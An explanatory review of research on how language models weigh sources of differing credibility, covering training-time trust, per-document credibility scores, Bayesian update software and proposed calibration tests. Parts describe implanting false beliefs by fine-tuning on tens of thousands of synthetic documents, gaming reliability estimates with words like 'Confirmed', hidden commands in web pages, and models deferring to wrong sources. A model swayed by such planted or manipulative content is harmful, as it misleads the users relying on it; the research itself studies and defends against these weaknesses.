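When a prompt contains no information about which source is better, a model's preference between them must come from training. While learning to predict text, a model could learn that claims from one website fit the rest of its data better than claims from another, and then learn more from the first website's new claims. Small models can do this with artificial labels. But in an experiment where tens of thousands of training documents repeated one false claim, the people and institutions behind the claim made almost no difference. Developers can also supply trust when the model answers a question, by giving it a credibility score for each document or by calculating the new probability in separate software. This helps a great deal when the scores are accurate, but several of the methods work poorly with middling scores.

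### Learning to trust a label

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested whether a model can learn to trust a label that has no meaning of its own. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced each name with a meaningless alias. In a definition such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", "qwerty" was a tag that stood for a source and "xyz" was the alias for Cleopatra. The two tags were random strings, so the model had no basis beforehand for trusting one over the other.

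The first stage of fine-tuning trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on these definitions and on separate documents containing questions and answers about the aliases. The answers always fitted the definitions marked with one tag and never fitted those marked with the other. For example, if a definition with the first tag said that xyz was Cleopatra, another document said that xyz was a queen. A definition with the second tag might say that abc was Socrates, while another document said that abc had lived in the UK.

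The second stage contained only definitions of new aliases, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, and no questions. The researchers then asked about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition. A model that ignored the tags would have done equally well with both. Over 20 runs, Pythia did better on aliases whose definitions had the reliable tag. The researchers describe the difference as small but significant, and it was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition about equally well, but it made less use of the unreliable ones when answering. The students in Hovland and Weiss's experiment, who learned the facts equally well from trusted and distrusted sources, showed a similar pattern.

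Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training changed how the model learned from later text. They also varied how reliable the tags were. When both tags were right half the time, the model treated them alike, and the gap widened as one tag became more reliable and the other less. How much the model learns from tagged text therefore depends on how reliable the tag is, which is necessary for giving a medium-credibility source intermediate trust. They did not compare the gap with the one Bayes' theorem implies, so a tag that is right 70% of the time may still get too much or too little trust.

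A tag that was right 95% of the time influenced the model more than the evidence about individual claims did, which is a reason for caution. The model absorbed this tag's occasional false definitions more than the other tag's occasional true ones, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

When the researchers introduced a third tag in the second stage, the model was better at naming the people behind the new tag's aliases than those behind the reliable tag's, so it may mainly have learned to discount the bad source. But when they combined the two stages, the reliable tag did better than the new one, and they have no explanation for the difference.

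The basic effect appeared in Pythia models with at least a billion parameters, in Llama 2 and two other model families, and in an image-classification network. It disappeared when the person's name came before the alias.

### Possible explanations

The researchers' main hypothesis is based on the gradient of a text, which gives the direction of the small parameter change that would make the model predict that text better. If the gradient of a definition points in nearly the same direction as the gradients of the matching answers, learning the definition also makes those answers more likely. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this alignment after the first stage, before the model had seen the new definitions, and found that it was closer for definitions with the reliable tag.

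Training on small batches of text is thought to encourage such alignment, and the effect did weaken as the researchers increased the batch size. But overall performance fell too, so this test can't establish the cause.

The model probably doesn't look up a definition's source when it answers. It could store definitions from the two sources differently and retrieve only the reliable ones, but when the researchers trained probes on its internal activations to detect which tag had introduced an alias, the probes failed with the standard word order. A model could therefore have learned less from a bad source without being able to identify later which of its beliefs came from it.

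The tags might also have acquired meanings such as "this is true" and "this is false". To test this, the researchers replaced the tags with the words "is" and "is not". The model learned the names better from "is" statements, but it did no better on questions such as which country the person lived in. The meaning of the tags therefore doesn't fully explain the effect.

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the process as inference to an explanation. One source's reliability would explain why other training documents agree with it and contradict another source, even though no single document mentions that reliability. This account describes what the model infers but not how training produces the inference. The paper also credits an earlier study by Berglund and colleagues with finding the effect, so the evidence doesn't rest on one experiment.

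### Web addresses as labels

All this work used artificial data. In ordinary pretraining, the nearest equivalent of a tag is a document's web address, which developers can place before the text. They have mostly done this to make training more efficient. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) proposes that a model may learn to prioritize documents from useful sources, which resembles implicit meta-learning. But in its experiments, topic labels that a model generated from the text worked about as well as addresses. This suggests a simpler explanation, that a label helps by grouping similar documents, whether or not it identifies the source.

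In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to match the average score that a standard model reached on nine tasks after 100 billion. Labels for a document's educational quality, topic or format gave no such speed-up. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that fine-grained quality labels gave the same speed-up as addresses, while coarse ones made no noticeable difference. Combining fine-grained labels with addresses was no better than using either alone.

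Only fine-grained labels separate medium-credibility sources from much better or worse ones. These experiments measured general performance, and labels for educational quality don't measure accuracy. A web address also reveals a document's subject and style. The faster learning is therefore only weak evidence that models trust better sites more.

A direct test would train models on contradictory claims from real sites with different records and then ask which claims they believe.

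### Training on false documents

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, studied what happens when a model reads many documents in support of a false claim. For each claim, they used a language model to write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that treated it as true. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the mixture. They tested 24 false claims of four kinds:

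| Kind of claim | Example | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | The belief survived challenges |
| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | The belief survived challenges |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | The belief mostly survived challenges |
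| Obvious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | The belief often failed under scrutiny |

The challenges included an instruction to reason from first principles and a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. The researchers also gave the models some tasks that depended on the claim without mentioning it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F was asked to write software for an oven. Claims placed in the prompt also affected responses to such tasks, but models often abandoned those claims when challenged.

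The best predictor of how successfully training implanted a false claim was the probability the model gave the claim beforehand, which accounted for nearly 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The direction of this relationship fits Bayes' theorem, since a claim with a higher prior needs less evidence. For example, a wrong opening year for an obscure bridge would be among the easiest false beliefs to implant.

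Slocum and colleagues then tested whether the apparent source of the documents mattered. They rewrote the documents so that the people and institutions in them were well known and credible, fictional but believable, or absent. This did not change how firmly the model held the false belief. Replacing technical terms with everyday language weakened the belief on some measures, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

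Two differences in design may explain why this seems to contradict the experiment with tags. The tags had a track record, because other documents had confirmed or contradicted their definitions, while Slocum's famous names had only whatever reputation they brought from the original training. The number of documents may matter even more. If each document came from a weak but independent source and had a likelihood ratio of 1.5, twenty of them would multiply the odds of the claim by about 3,300, and 40,000 would overwhelm almost any prior. Better sources would add almost nothing. A comparison with a few dozen documents would be a more sensitive test of whether the source matters.

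The documents all came from the same invented account, so they were not independent. The researchers added a notice to each one stating that it was synthetic and was meant to make the model believe something false. The notices weakened the model's belief in the obvious falsehoods but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible claims. When asked, the model could recognise the documents as false, but it still learned their content. It completely avoided adopting the claims only when training conversations included instructions to pretend they were true.

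A reader commenting on *Negation neglect*, a forum post about models that fail to learn negations from their training data, asked what this means for fiction. If a novel said that the singer Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic medal, and no text denied it, a model might learn this as a fact. The reader proposed no test of this. But a model trained on many novels might learn to treat their claims differently from a newspaper's, so results from fine-tuning may not apply to ordinary pretraining.

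Repetition matters too. In Slocum's experiments, false beliefs usually emerged after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. *Layer of Truth* studies the same question in continual pretraining, where developers train a finished model on new text. It writes plausible errors about uncontroversial facts in the styles of social media, news, forums, wikis and academic writing, and varies the ratio of false to clean text. The abstract reports that beliefs changed after minimal exposure, but gives no threshold and doesn't compare the five styles. That comparison would help show whether a claim in a forum post changes a model less than the same claim in an academic text.

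### Giving the model a score for each document

A developer who can't rely on trust learned in training can indicate in the prompt what the model should trust. One approach is to train a model to believe whatever appears in a marked section of the prompt. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) did this with 200 to 500 documents per fact. The trained models believed new facts in the marked section more firmly than ordinary models did, but they gave in to repeated objections more easily than models trained on documents about one particular fact. Because this method teaches the model to trust everything in the section, it offers no obvious way to represent a source that is right 70% of the time.

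A credibility score can represent a medium-credibility source. In 2024, Pan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on prompts that gave a score for each document, so that the model would learn to give low-scored documents less weight. *CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposed a method that needs no further training. It changes the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each part of the input contributes to the next step of processing. Each of a model's many attention heads has its own set of weights. CrAM multiplies a head's weights on a document's words by a scaled credibility score, then adjusts all of that head's weights so that they again add up to 1.

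The method changes only some attention heads. To choose them, the researchers gave the model questions with a false document and turned off attention to that document in one head at a time. They selected the heads where this most reduced the probability of the false answer.

In the main test, each question came with four relevant Wikipedia passages and one false document written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers gave the passages a score of 10 and the false document a score of 1. The table shows the percentage of exactly correct answers to TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions:

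| Model | No documents | Four good documents | False one added | Scores in prompt | CrAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | 28.0 | 55.3 | 25.0 | 27.4 | 52.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 50.4 | 62.5 | 28.0 | 23.1 | 59.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.7 | 64.3 | 36.8 | 53.5 | 64.4 |

One false document more than cancelled the benefit of four good ones, and CrAM restored nearly all of that benefit. Just stating the scores in the prompt helped Llama 3 a great deal but made Llama 2 worse. CrAM also outperformed Pan's fine-tuned model with one, two or three false documents. These models are all old now, and newer ones may make better use of scores in a prompt.

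On another set of questions, CrAM did better with the false document than the unmodified model did without it. Deng and colleagues suspect that the false documents revealed the right answer by denying it, for example by saying that the first Nobel Prize in Physics went to Einstein and not to Röntgen. Real errors seldom reveal the right answer this way, so the method may work less well on the web than it did in this test.

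#### What happens to a middling score

CrAM's scaling causes a problem for medium-credibility sources. It is

scaled score = (score − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

so the worst document always gets 0 and the best always gets 1, however good or bad they are. Suppose the reference work has a score of 95, the regional news site 70 and the hoax site 10. The news site's scaled score then depends entirely on what else the search returns:

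| Documents found | Reference work | Regional news site | Hoax site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference work and news site | 1 | 0 | not found |
| All three | 1 | 0.71 | 0 |
| News site and hoax site | not found | 1 | 0 |

In the first search, the selected heads give the news site no attention, just as they would give none to a hoax. In the last, they give it as much as they would give the best reference work. If the news site is the only document, or all the documents have the same score, the formula divides zero by zero, and the developer needs another rule. The main test used only two scores, so it could not reveal any of this.

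Under the same formula, if a rater mistakenly gives an accurate archive page the lowest score, the selected heads will give it no weight. Deng and colleagues tested imperfect scores by having GPT-3.5 Turbo rate the documents, and CrAM still did better than the alternatives, including discarding every document that scored below a threshold. This suggests that the method tolerates some scoring errors, but every document in the test was either a Wikipedia passage or deliberate misinformation.

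A model can also misuse a score that it reads in a prompt. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave a Gemma and a Qwen model four-option multiple-choice questions and told them that a predictor with a stated accuracy had chosen one of the options. A predictor with 25% accuracy provides no evidence if its errors are evenly spread, and one with 0% accuracy rules out the option it chose. Both models still moved substantially towards the predictor's option in both cases. They also moved further at a stated accuracy of 1% than at 5%. They apparently treated the suggestion itself as evidence and only partly used the stated accuracy.

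### Using source ratings in fact-checking

Real search results contain more ambiguous sources than Deng's test does. In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues built a dataset called CONFACT from 3,180 claims that professional fact-checkers had assessed. They turned each claim into a yes/no question, collected the top ten Google results, and used GPT-4 to decide whether each page supported or refuted the claim. The pages disagreed on 611 of the claims. For example, an Iranian news agency reported that the footballer Paul Pogba had left the French national team over remarks by President Macron, but the BBC refuted this.

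Human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of these claims and rated the sources. They tended to trust mainstream outlets too much by the standard of Media Bias/Fact Check. They rated as trustworthy 69.8% of the misleading sources that the website considered unreliable. People who supply scores for a model may therefore make the same mistake the scores are meant to correct.

The researchers used Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings where they existed. For other sites, they had a language model search for information about the publisher and write a description, which a second model converted into a score between 0 and 1. They then tried adding source information at three points. They removed documents from sources with low credibility, changed the ranking of passages, or gave the answering model a description of each source. The ranking formula was

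ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

where β sets how much relevance the system will give up for a better source. For example, the regional article might have a relevance of 0.9 and a credibility of 0.7, compared with 0.6 and 0.95 for a general page in the reference work. With β = 0.5, the regional article ranks first, at 1.25 against about 1.08. With β = 2, the reference work wins by 2.5 to 2.3. The best value of β depends on the questions, and a developer can only find it by testing.

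Ge and colleagues also tried rounding credibility to 0 or 1 at a threshold. The regional site would count as fully credible with a threshold of 0.6 and as not credible with 0.8. Giving the answering model a written description preserves more detail, such as that a site is careful about council meetings but careless about history, although the model must then work out how much weight that deserves.

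The researchers report that source information significantly improved performance when used effectively. But a program that always answered "no" would be right on 79.5% of CONFACT's questions, because "no" is the correct answer to 486 of the 611. For this reason, they also report the macro-F1 score, which gives the "yes" and "no" classes equal weight.

### Calculating the update outside the model

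The language model can extract only the claims and leave the probability calculation to software. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* describes a memory for AI agents that keeps a probability for every possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer. For a statement with reliability r, the software assigns r to the stated value, splits the remainder evenly among the other values, and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.

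The author tested this on artificial sequences of contradictory statements. With the same reliability for every statement, the software scored 67.1 out of 100, while accepting the latest statement scored 73.5. When the software received each source's true reliability, it scored 100, compared with 74.3 for accepting the latest statement and 48.2 for choosing the most frequent one.

Assigning every source the same fixed reliability does so badly because the calculation then depends only on how many sources give each answer. Suppose a bridge opened in either 1931 or 1934, with equal probability. A record that is right 95% of the time gives 1934, and two independent forum posts, each right 55% of the time, give 1931. With the correct reliabilities, the probability of 1934 is 93%. If the software assigns 70% to all three sources, that probability is only 30%.

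The perfect score shows that the method works when it is given the correct reliability values, but nobody has those values outside a test. The paper also tested the method with a language model estimating reliability from wording. The model gave confident statements an average of 0.95 and hedged ones 0.23. With these estimates, the method again scored 100 in 48 scenarios where confidence matched accuracy, compared with 90 for a language model that read all the statements. In 12 other scenarios, where the false statements sounded confident and the true ones hesitant, the method scored 0.

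An attacker can easily exploit a system that infers reliability from wording. A false statement that began with "Confirmed" and ended with "verified" received a reliability of 0.96. The proposed solution is to cap the reliability a statement can get from its wording, with a separate limit for each channel, such as a low one for scraped web pages. With a limit of 0.2, even 50 false statements could not overturn a belief based on four trusted ones. At that limit, if there are only two possible values, repeating a false claim can't make it more likely.

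The protection failed when the limit was above about 0.55, and medium-credibility sources are more reliable than that. When a fact has two possible values, 14 statements with a reliability of 70% outweigh four with a reliability of 95% if the software treats them as independent. Lowering the limit can also reduce accuracy, which fell from an average of 100% to 54% when true corrections arrived through a channel with a limit of 0.3. A better solution is to keep the source's reliability at 70% and count its copied statements only once.

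### Counting observations instead of reports

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained models to do this. Their prompts contained yes/no reports, links showing which reports copied earlier ones, and the number of times each source had been right and wrong. If any accuracy between 0 and 1 is equally plausible beforehand, then the likelihood ratio of one report is

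(number right + 1) / (number wrong + 1)

A source that has been right 7 times out of 10 has a ratio of 8/4, or 2. If it has been right 70 times out of 100, the ratio is 71/31, or about 2.29. The longer record deserves more weight because it leaves less doubt about the source's accuracy. An unknown source has a ratio of 1, so its report changes nothing.

Two separate observations from the source with 7 correct reports have a combined ratio of 3.6, compared with 4 for one observation from each of two sources with that record. The first pair is weaker because, if the source is less reliable than its record suggests, both reports are less reliable. A copied report adds nothing in either case.

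The researchers fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. One version of each learned only from the correct probabilities. The other was also trained to keep its answer the same when a prompt added only copied reports, change it by the right amount when a prompt added a new observation, and ignore the order of reports. This second version's errors when updating on new evidence were 41% to 44% smaller. Eight copied reports changed the first version's odds by a factor of about 3 on average, and the second's by about 1.1.

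The second version still responded to new reports. In pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a report was a copy or a new observation, the standard Qwen model's response changed by about 3% of the correct amount, and the second version's by about 78%. Part of the gain could come from the additional prompts, since the second version trained on 13 variants of each case and the first on only seven.

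The main limitation is that the prompts stated which reports were copies, while on the web a model would first have to discover this. A simple program could calculate every correct answer from the information in the prompts, so the training would be useful mainly for text that a program can't parse.

### Where a reliability estimate could come from

Errors in reliability estimates cause errors in any update calculated from them, and the resulting errors grow as reports accumulate. Suppose five independent sources answer "yes" to a question that was equally likely to have either answer. If the software is set to treat each source as right 70% of the time, it calculates a 98.6% probability that the answer is "yes". If the sources are actually right only 55% of the time, the correct figure is 73%.

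Wording is the easiest signal to obtain, but anyone can write confidently. Professional ratings are harder to manipulate, but they don't measure the percentage of a source's claims that are true, and they don't cover most forum posters or small sites. Ratings generated by a language model can fill some of these gaps, though they agree only moderately with expert scores. The trust that a model learns implicitly in training would cover many more sources, but nobody can extract it as a number.

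A source's record on checked claims is the most direct evidence of its accuracy. In the formula that Huang and colleagues use, a source that was right in 7 of 10 checks has an estimated accuracy of 67%, with a standard deviation of 13 percentage points. If it was right in 70 of 100 checks, the estimate is 70% and the standard deviation is under 5 points. Ten checks are enough to distinguish the regional news site from a very bad source, but not to tell whether it is right 60% or 80% of the time.

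The checks also have to cover the right kind of claim. For the bridge, 50 checked opening dates of other bridges would be better evidence than 500 checked reports of council meetings. Models might transfer too much trust from one kind of claim to another, or too little. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) examines how models generalise a record by giving fictional informants identical histories and comparing natural with spiritual explanations of the same event.

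## What calibrated source trust would look like and how to test it

A model's trust in sources is calibrated if claims it gives a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time, whichever kind of source they came from. To test this, a researcher can collect claims from many sources, record the probability the model gives each claim before and after reading the source, and find out which claims are true. The researcher then groups the claims by the reliability of their sources and by the probability the model gave them before reading. In each group, the average probability after reading should match the share of claims that are true.

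A single claim can't show whether a model is calibrated. Even if the bridge opened in 1931, a model that gave this date a 10% chance may have reasoned well. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge a model's change of mind by the evidence it had, because credible evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. Calibration is compatible with this view because it uses outcomes only to judge a model's performance over many claims.

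### Calibration error and the Brier score

Calibration error is the average gap between the probabilities and the results, with larger groups counting for more:

calibration error = Σ (claims in group / all claims) × |average probability − share true|

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability of each claim and its outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

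Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who gives every claim 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose three models read ten claims from a site that is right 90% of the time and ten from a site that is right half the time. The models have no other information. Nine claims from the good site and five from the weak one are true.

| Model | Good site | Weak site | Calibration error | Brier score |
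|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 90% | 50% | 0 | 0.170 |
| Same trust in both sites | 70% | 70% | 0.200 | 0.210 |
| Right order, too much trust | 99% | 80% | 0.195 | 0.219 |

The model in the last row always ranks the good site above the weak one, so it would do very well on a measure of source discernment. But its Brier score is worse than that of the model that treats both sites the same.

Calibration error also depends on how the claims are grouped. Researchers usually group claims that received similar probabilities. By that method, the model that gives every claim 70% has an error of zero, because 14 of the 20 claims are true. It trusts one site too little and the other too much, but the two mistakes cancel out. Grouping the claims by source reveals both mistakes.

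A model can also be miscalibrated because it always moves by the same amount. Suppose that whenever a source affirms a claim, a model moves its probability halfway from the prior to 100%. The table compares this rule with Bayes' theorem for sources that answer yes/no questions and are equally accurate on true and false claims:

| Prior | After a 55% source | After a 70% source | After a 90% source | Halfway rule |
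|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 21% | 50% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| 90% | 92% | 95% | 99% | 95% |

The halfway rule is almost right for a source that is correct 70% of the time when the prior is 50% or 90%. A test that included only those cases would make the rule look like good judgment. But when the prior is 10% and the source is correct 55% of the time, the rule puts the claim's probability at 55%, when it should be 12%.

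Moving an answer halfway toward a source's claim causes another problem when the answer is a date. In a simulation, Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated a model's revised answer as its first answer plus a fraction of the distance to the claim. This makes sense for estimates of a crowd's size, but the midpoint between 1934 and 1931 is the middle of 1932, a date no source gave.

### What existing tests cover

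Most experiments compare sources whose credibility differs widely. Ahdritz and Kleiman describe their test as using "sources of radically differing credibility". Li and colleagues compared track records of 95% and 55%, and Zhang and colleagues compared an observer who was right seven times out of eight with one who did no better than chance. A model could rank all these sources correctly by treating everyone above 60% as certain and everyone else as worthless, but it would then be wrong about every medium-credibility source.

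A few experiments include intermediate levels. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* used nine stated accuracies, from 0% to 100%, for a predictor that picked one of four options. If the predictor's errors are evenly spread and its accuracy is r, its choice should change the log-odds of that option by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

For an accuracy of 70%, this is ln 7, which means the odds become seven times as high. As the stated accuracy rises from 5% to 95%, this factor should grow 361-fold, but it grew about 4.3-fold in Qwen 3.5 2B and 1.5-fold in Gemma 4 E2B. Both models moved away from an option when a professor said it was not the answer, so they could use negative evidence stated in words, but they mostly failed to infer it from a low stated accuracy. Both models are very small, so larger ones may do better.

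Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, tested larger models with three stated accuracies. Each model first answered a multiple-choice question alone. It then saw the question again with a statement that a source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the models switched to that option after initially answering correctly:

| Model | 20% source | 50% source | 90% source |
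|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.4% | 7.0% | 9.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.6% | 2.1% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.3% | 8.8% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 28.2% | 25.9% |

The stated accuracy had no visible effect on Qwen3-32B and little effect on GPT-5.4. Gemma responded strongly, but whether it responded too strongly depends on how confident it was in its own answer. Suppose a question has ten options and a model gives its own answer 90%, with the rest divided equally. If a source that is right 90% of the time, with evenly spread errors, picks a different option, the two options become equally likely. A less confident model should switch. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore describe their results as sensitivity to stated reliability rather than calibration. They note that judging proper trust would also require the model's confidence, the source's verified competence and evidence about the task.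 The small percentages are also uncertain, because the researchers didn't report how often models switch to the same option without a source.

Shapira and colleagues found that four newer models, two from the GPT-5.6 series and two from Claude 5, followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose. They also showed why a test must include cases where the model should change its answer. In one experiment, half the questions were ones the model had first answered wrongly, and for these the prompt suggested the right answer. Claude Opus 5 adopted a user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. This lower rate doesn't show that Opus was more discerning, because it also adopted suggestions from credible sources only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

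The more a prompt reduced a model's deference to users, the more it also tended to reduce the model's use of credible sources. A developer who measured only resistance to false claims could therefore mistake a model that underuses credible sources for a well-calibrated one.

None of these designs can measure calibration directly, because the experimenters decided which claims were true without regard to the source. Ravikiran and Vohra's "90% reliable" source was wrong every time in the conditions that stated its reliability. In the experiment with 132 news sites, most of the claims attributed to even the best newspapers were false, so a model that trusted each newspaper as much as its real articles deserve would have looked far too trusting.

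### A test for the middle of the scale

A better test could start with fictional facts and sources. A computer program would create a source with a stated accuracy of 70% and make its claims true 70% of the time. The program could easily do this for any reliability, prior and number of reports, and it could calculate the correct probabilities exactly. This part would test whether a model can use a stated reliability.

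The other part would use real articles from named outlets, without stating the outlets' records, so the model would have to know or estimate how reliable each outlet is. If a model did well with fictional sources and badly with real ones, it would probably be misjudging the outlets' reliability. If it did badly with both, better reliability ratings alone wouldn't help.

The real articles should vary in these ways:

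| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Reliability of the source on this kind of claim | 55%, 65%, 75%, 85%, 95% |
| Probability the model gives the claim beforehand | Low, middling, high |
| Subject | Well known, obscure |
| Reports | One report, a report and its copy, two independent reports |

Researchers should report results separately for well-known and obscure subjects, because a model may be overconfident about obscure ones. If a second report is copied from the first, the probability the model gives the claim should not change. If two independent reports make the same claim, researchers can find the correct probability by counting how often claims supported by such pairs turn out to be true.

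The test should use errors the outlets really made, not artificial ones such as doubled numbers or swapped names. Several outlets sometimes make the same mistake, such as dating a building to the year construction began, and a test with artificial errors would miss these shared mistakes.

#### Cost and truth data

Telling medium-credibility sources apart requires checking many claims from each. If 70 of 100 claims from a source are true, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish a source that is right 65% of the time from one that is right 75% of the time. With 400 claims, the margin is about 4.5 points. Five reliability levels and three levels of prior probability make 15 groups, so a test with 400 claims in each would need 6,000 claims. At ten minutes per claim, fact-checking them all would take 1,000 hours, or 2,000 if a second person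 also checked every claim.

The model runs could be much cheaper. Asking for a probability before any report and after each of the three kinds of report would require 24,000 answers per model. Estimating probabilities from repeated answers takes far more. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* used 200 answers to each of 200 questions at each of nine accuracies, or 360,000 answers per model, and says the expense limited it to models with two to four billion parameters.

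The hardest part of the test is finding out whether each claim is true without relying on the news outlets. Researchers could check many factual claims against public registers, court records, election results and engineers' archives. They should sample claims at random rather than use those picked by professional fact-checkers, who concentrate on claims that attract attention. They should also report how many claims they couldn't check. Excluding these could make some outlets look better than they are, since a fabricated anecdote is often harder to check than an election result.

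Trust in a source must also depend on the subject. Ashkinaze and colleagues note that Drugs.com is more credible on drugs than on films, and that nobody has large-scale reliability data by source and claim. A test could start with a few subjects that have good public records, such as local construction or court cases, though its results might not apply to other subjects.

Models know different facts, so the researchers would have to re-sort the claims by prior probability for each model. A model may also have been trained on some of the articles, in which case its prior already reflects what they reported. Using articles published after the training data ends would avoid this problem, but those articles can't cover everything a model already knows well.

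#### How to ask for a probability

A model's stated probability depends on how the researcher asks for it. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) asked models to estimate a statement's probability before and after giving them evidence for or against it. When asked for one number, models often gave extreme values. If a model starts at 100%, a test can't detect any increase in its confidence.

Jhang also asked models for five estimates with a weight for each, and averaged them. This reduced the share of extreme answers in all 15 setups, by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points, but in some setups it also made the models respond much less to new information. Researchers should therefore compare at least two ways of asking before they attribute poor calibration to the model.

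Small changes in wording also affect the result. In 13 of the 15 setups, models moved less in the right direction, by 2 to 9 points, when the information began with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned". Some discount for hearsay is sensible, but we can't tell from Jhang's data whether this one was too large, because the data include only the direction in which each answer should move. Li and colleagues found that the layout of evidence can matter even more. Three models almost ignored 16 new coin tosses that continued an earlier line of results, but responded to the same tosses when they were on a separate line.

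Probabilities before and after a report also reveal how reliable the model took the source to be. For a yes/no source that is equally accurate on true and false claims, divide the odds after the report by the odds before it to get the likelihood ratio L. The reliability the model credited to the source is then

L / (1 + L)

If a model raises its probability for a claim from 10% to 15% because of a source that is 70% reliable, the likelihood ratio L is about 1.59, which means the model treated the source as 61% reliable. The model therefore updated in the right direction but gave the source too little weight.

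*Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) estimates how reliable a model treats sources as being when the prompt describes them as 80% reliable. When the model used a source's report, it treated white-described sources as 81% reliable and Black-described ones as 85% reliable. But it declined to use the report more often when the source was described as Black, so over all sessions the figures were 78% and 69%. A test that discarded refusals would have found a small bias in the opposite direction. Researchers should therefore count a refusal to use a source as a result, and check whether irrelevant descriptions change the model's trust.

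### What a good answer says

Even a model with well-calibrated probabilities still has to turn them into a useful answer. After it reads the regional news site's article about the bridge, the probability of 1934 is about 85% and that of 1931 about 10%. Three possible replies are:

| Approach | Reply |
|---|---|
| Deferring | The bridge opened in 1931. |
| Dismissing | The bridge opened in 1934. |
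| Calibrated | The bridge most likely opened in 1934. A regional news site gives 1931, but I think that is much less likely. |

The dismissing and calibrated replies give the same year, so a test that graded only the year would score them equally. If a flat statement counts as 100% confidence, the dismissing reply has an expected Brier score of 0.150 for the claim that the bridge opened in 1934. A reply that gives 85% has an expected score of 0.128, and the deferring reply, which gives 1934 a probability of zero, has 0.850. The gap between the first two scores is small, which is another reason a test needs many questions.

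The best reply may also explain the disagreement. If the model has information that construction began in 1931, its reply can explain that the site probably confused the two dates. This explanation is more useful to the reader than a percentage, and the reader can check it.

A model should attribute a claim when its answer depends mainly on one source. If the article were its only information about the bridge, it could attribute the 1931 opening date to the regional news site and say that it couldn't confirm the date. The model should also hedge if the remaining doubt could affect what the reader does, because a reader may assume that the model endorses any source it names. "According to a regional news site, the bridge opened in 1931" is accurate even if the year is wrong.

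Whether to search further depends on the stakes. Suppose checking the council's archive would reduce the chance of a wrong answer from 15% to 2%. The search is worthwhile if a mistake would be more than about eight times as bad for the user as waiting for the search. Someone who is just curious may prefer an immediate answer, but someone about to engrave the date on a plaque should want the model to keep looking.

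If the model can't search further and no answer is likely enough to be useful, it should abstain. For example, suppose its only evidence is a forum post that names 1931, from a poster who is right only 10% of the time. That would make 1931 the most likely of the 51 possible years, but the model should still say that it doesn't know. It could mention the post as a lead.

### What developers ask of their models

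Developers publish documents describing how their models should behave. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic writes that it wants its model Claude to be exceptionally helpful while also being honest and thoughtful. Anthropic's website says the company may also give Claude guidelines on subjects such as medical advice and tool use. These guidelines could cover in more detail how to treat preprints or search results.

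OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command, which determines whose instructions a model follows when instructions conflict. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes a related rule from the first version of the Model Spec. By default, models were to treat quoted text, attached files and tool outputs as untrusted data, and any instructions in them as information rather than orders.

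This rule protects a user if a web page contains a hidden command to recommend a product. It doesn't determine how far the model should believe a page's claim that a bridge opened in 1931, which may be wrong even if the page contains no commands. OpenAI's principle "Seek the truth together", from its announcement of another version, is more relevant to belief. But a general commitment to honesty or truth doesn't specify how much weight a model should give a site that is right 70% of the time.

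### Who should set the weights

Other people can inspect and challenge expert ratings, because a rating organisation can publish its criteria, hear objections from publishers and apply the same rules to everyone. Models sometimes judge small outlets much less sensibly. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 gave the *Witney Gazette*, a local English newspaper, medium credibility because it appeared to be a local news site. Media Bias/Fact Check gives it high credibility. The same model rated another site low because it had no information about it, which treats an unknown source as a bad one.

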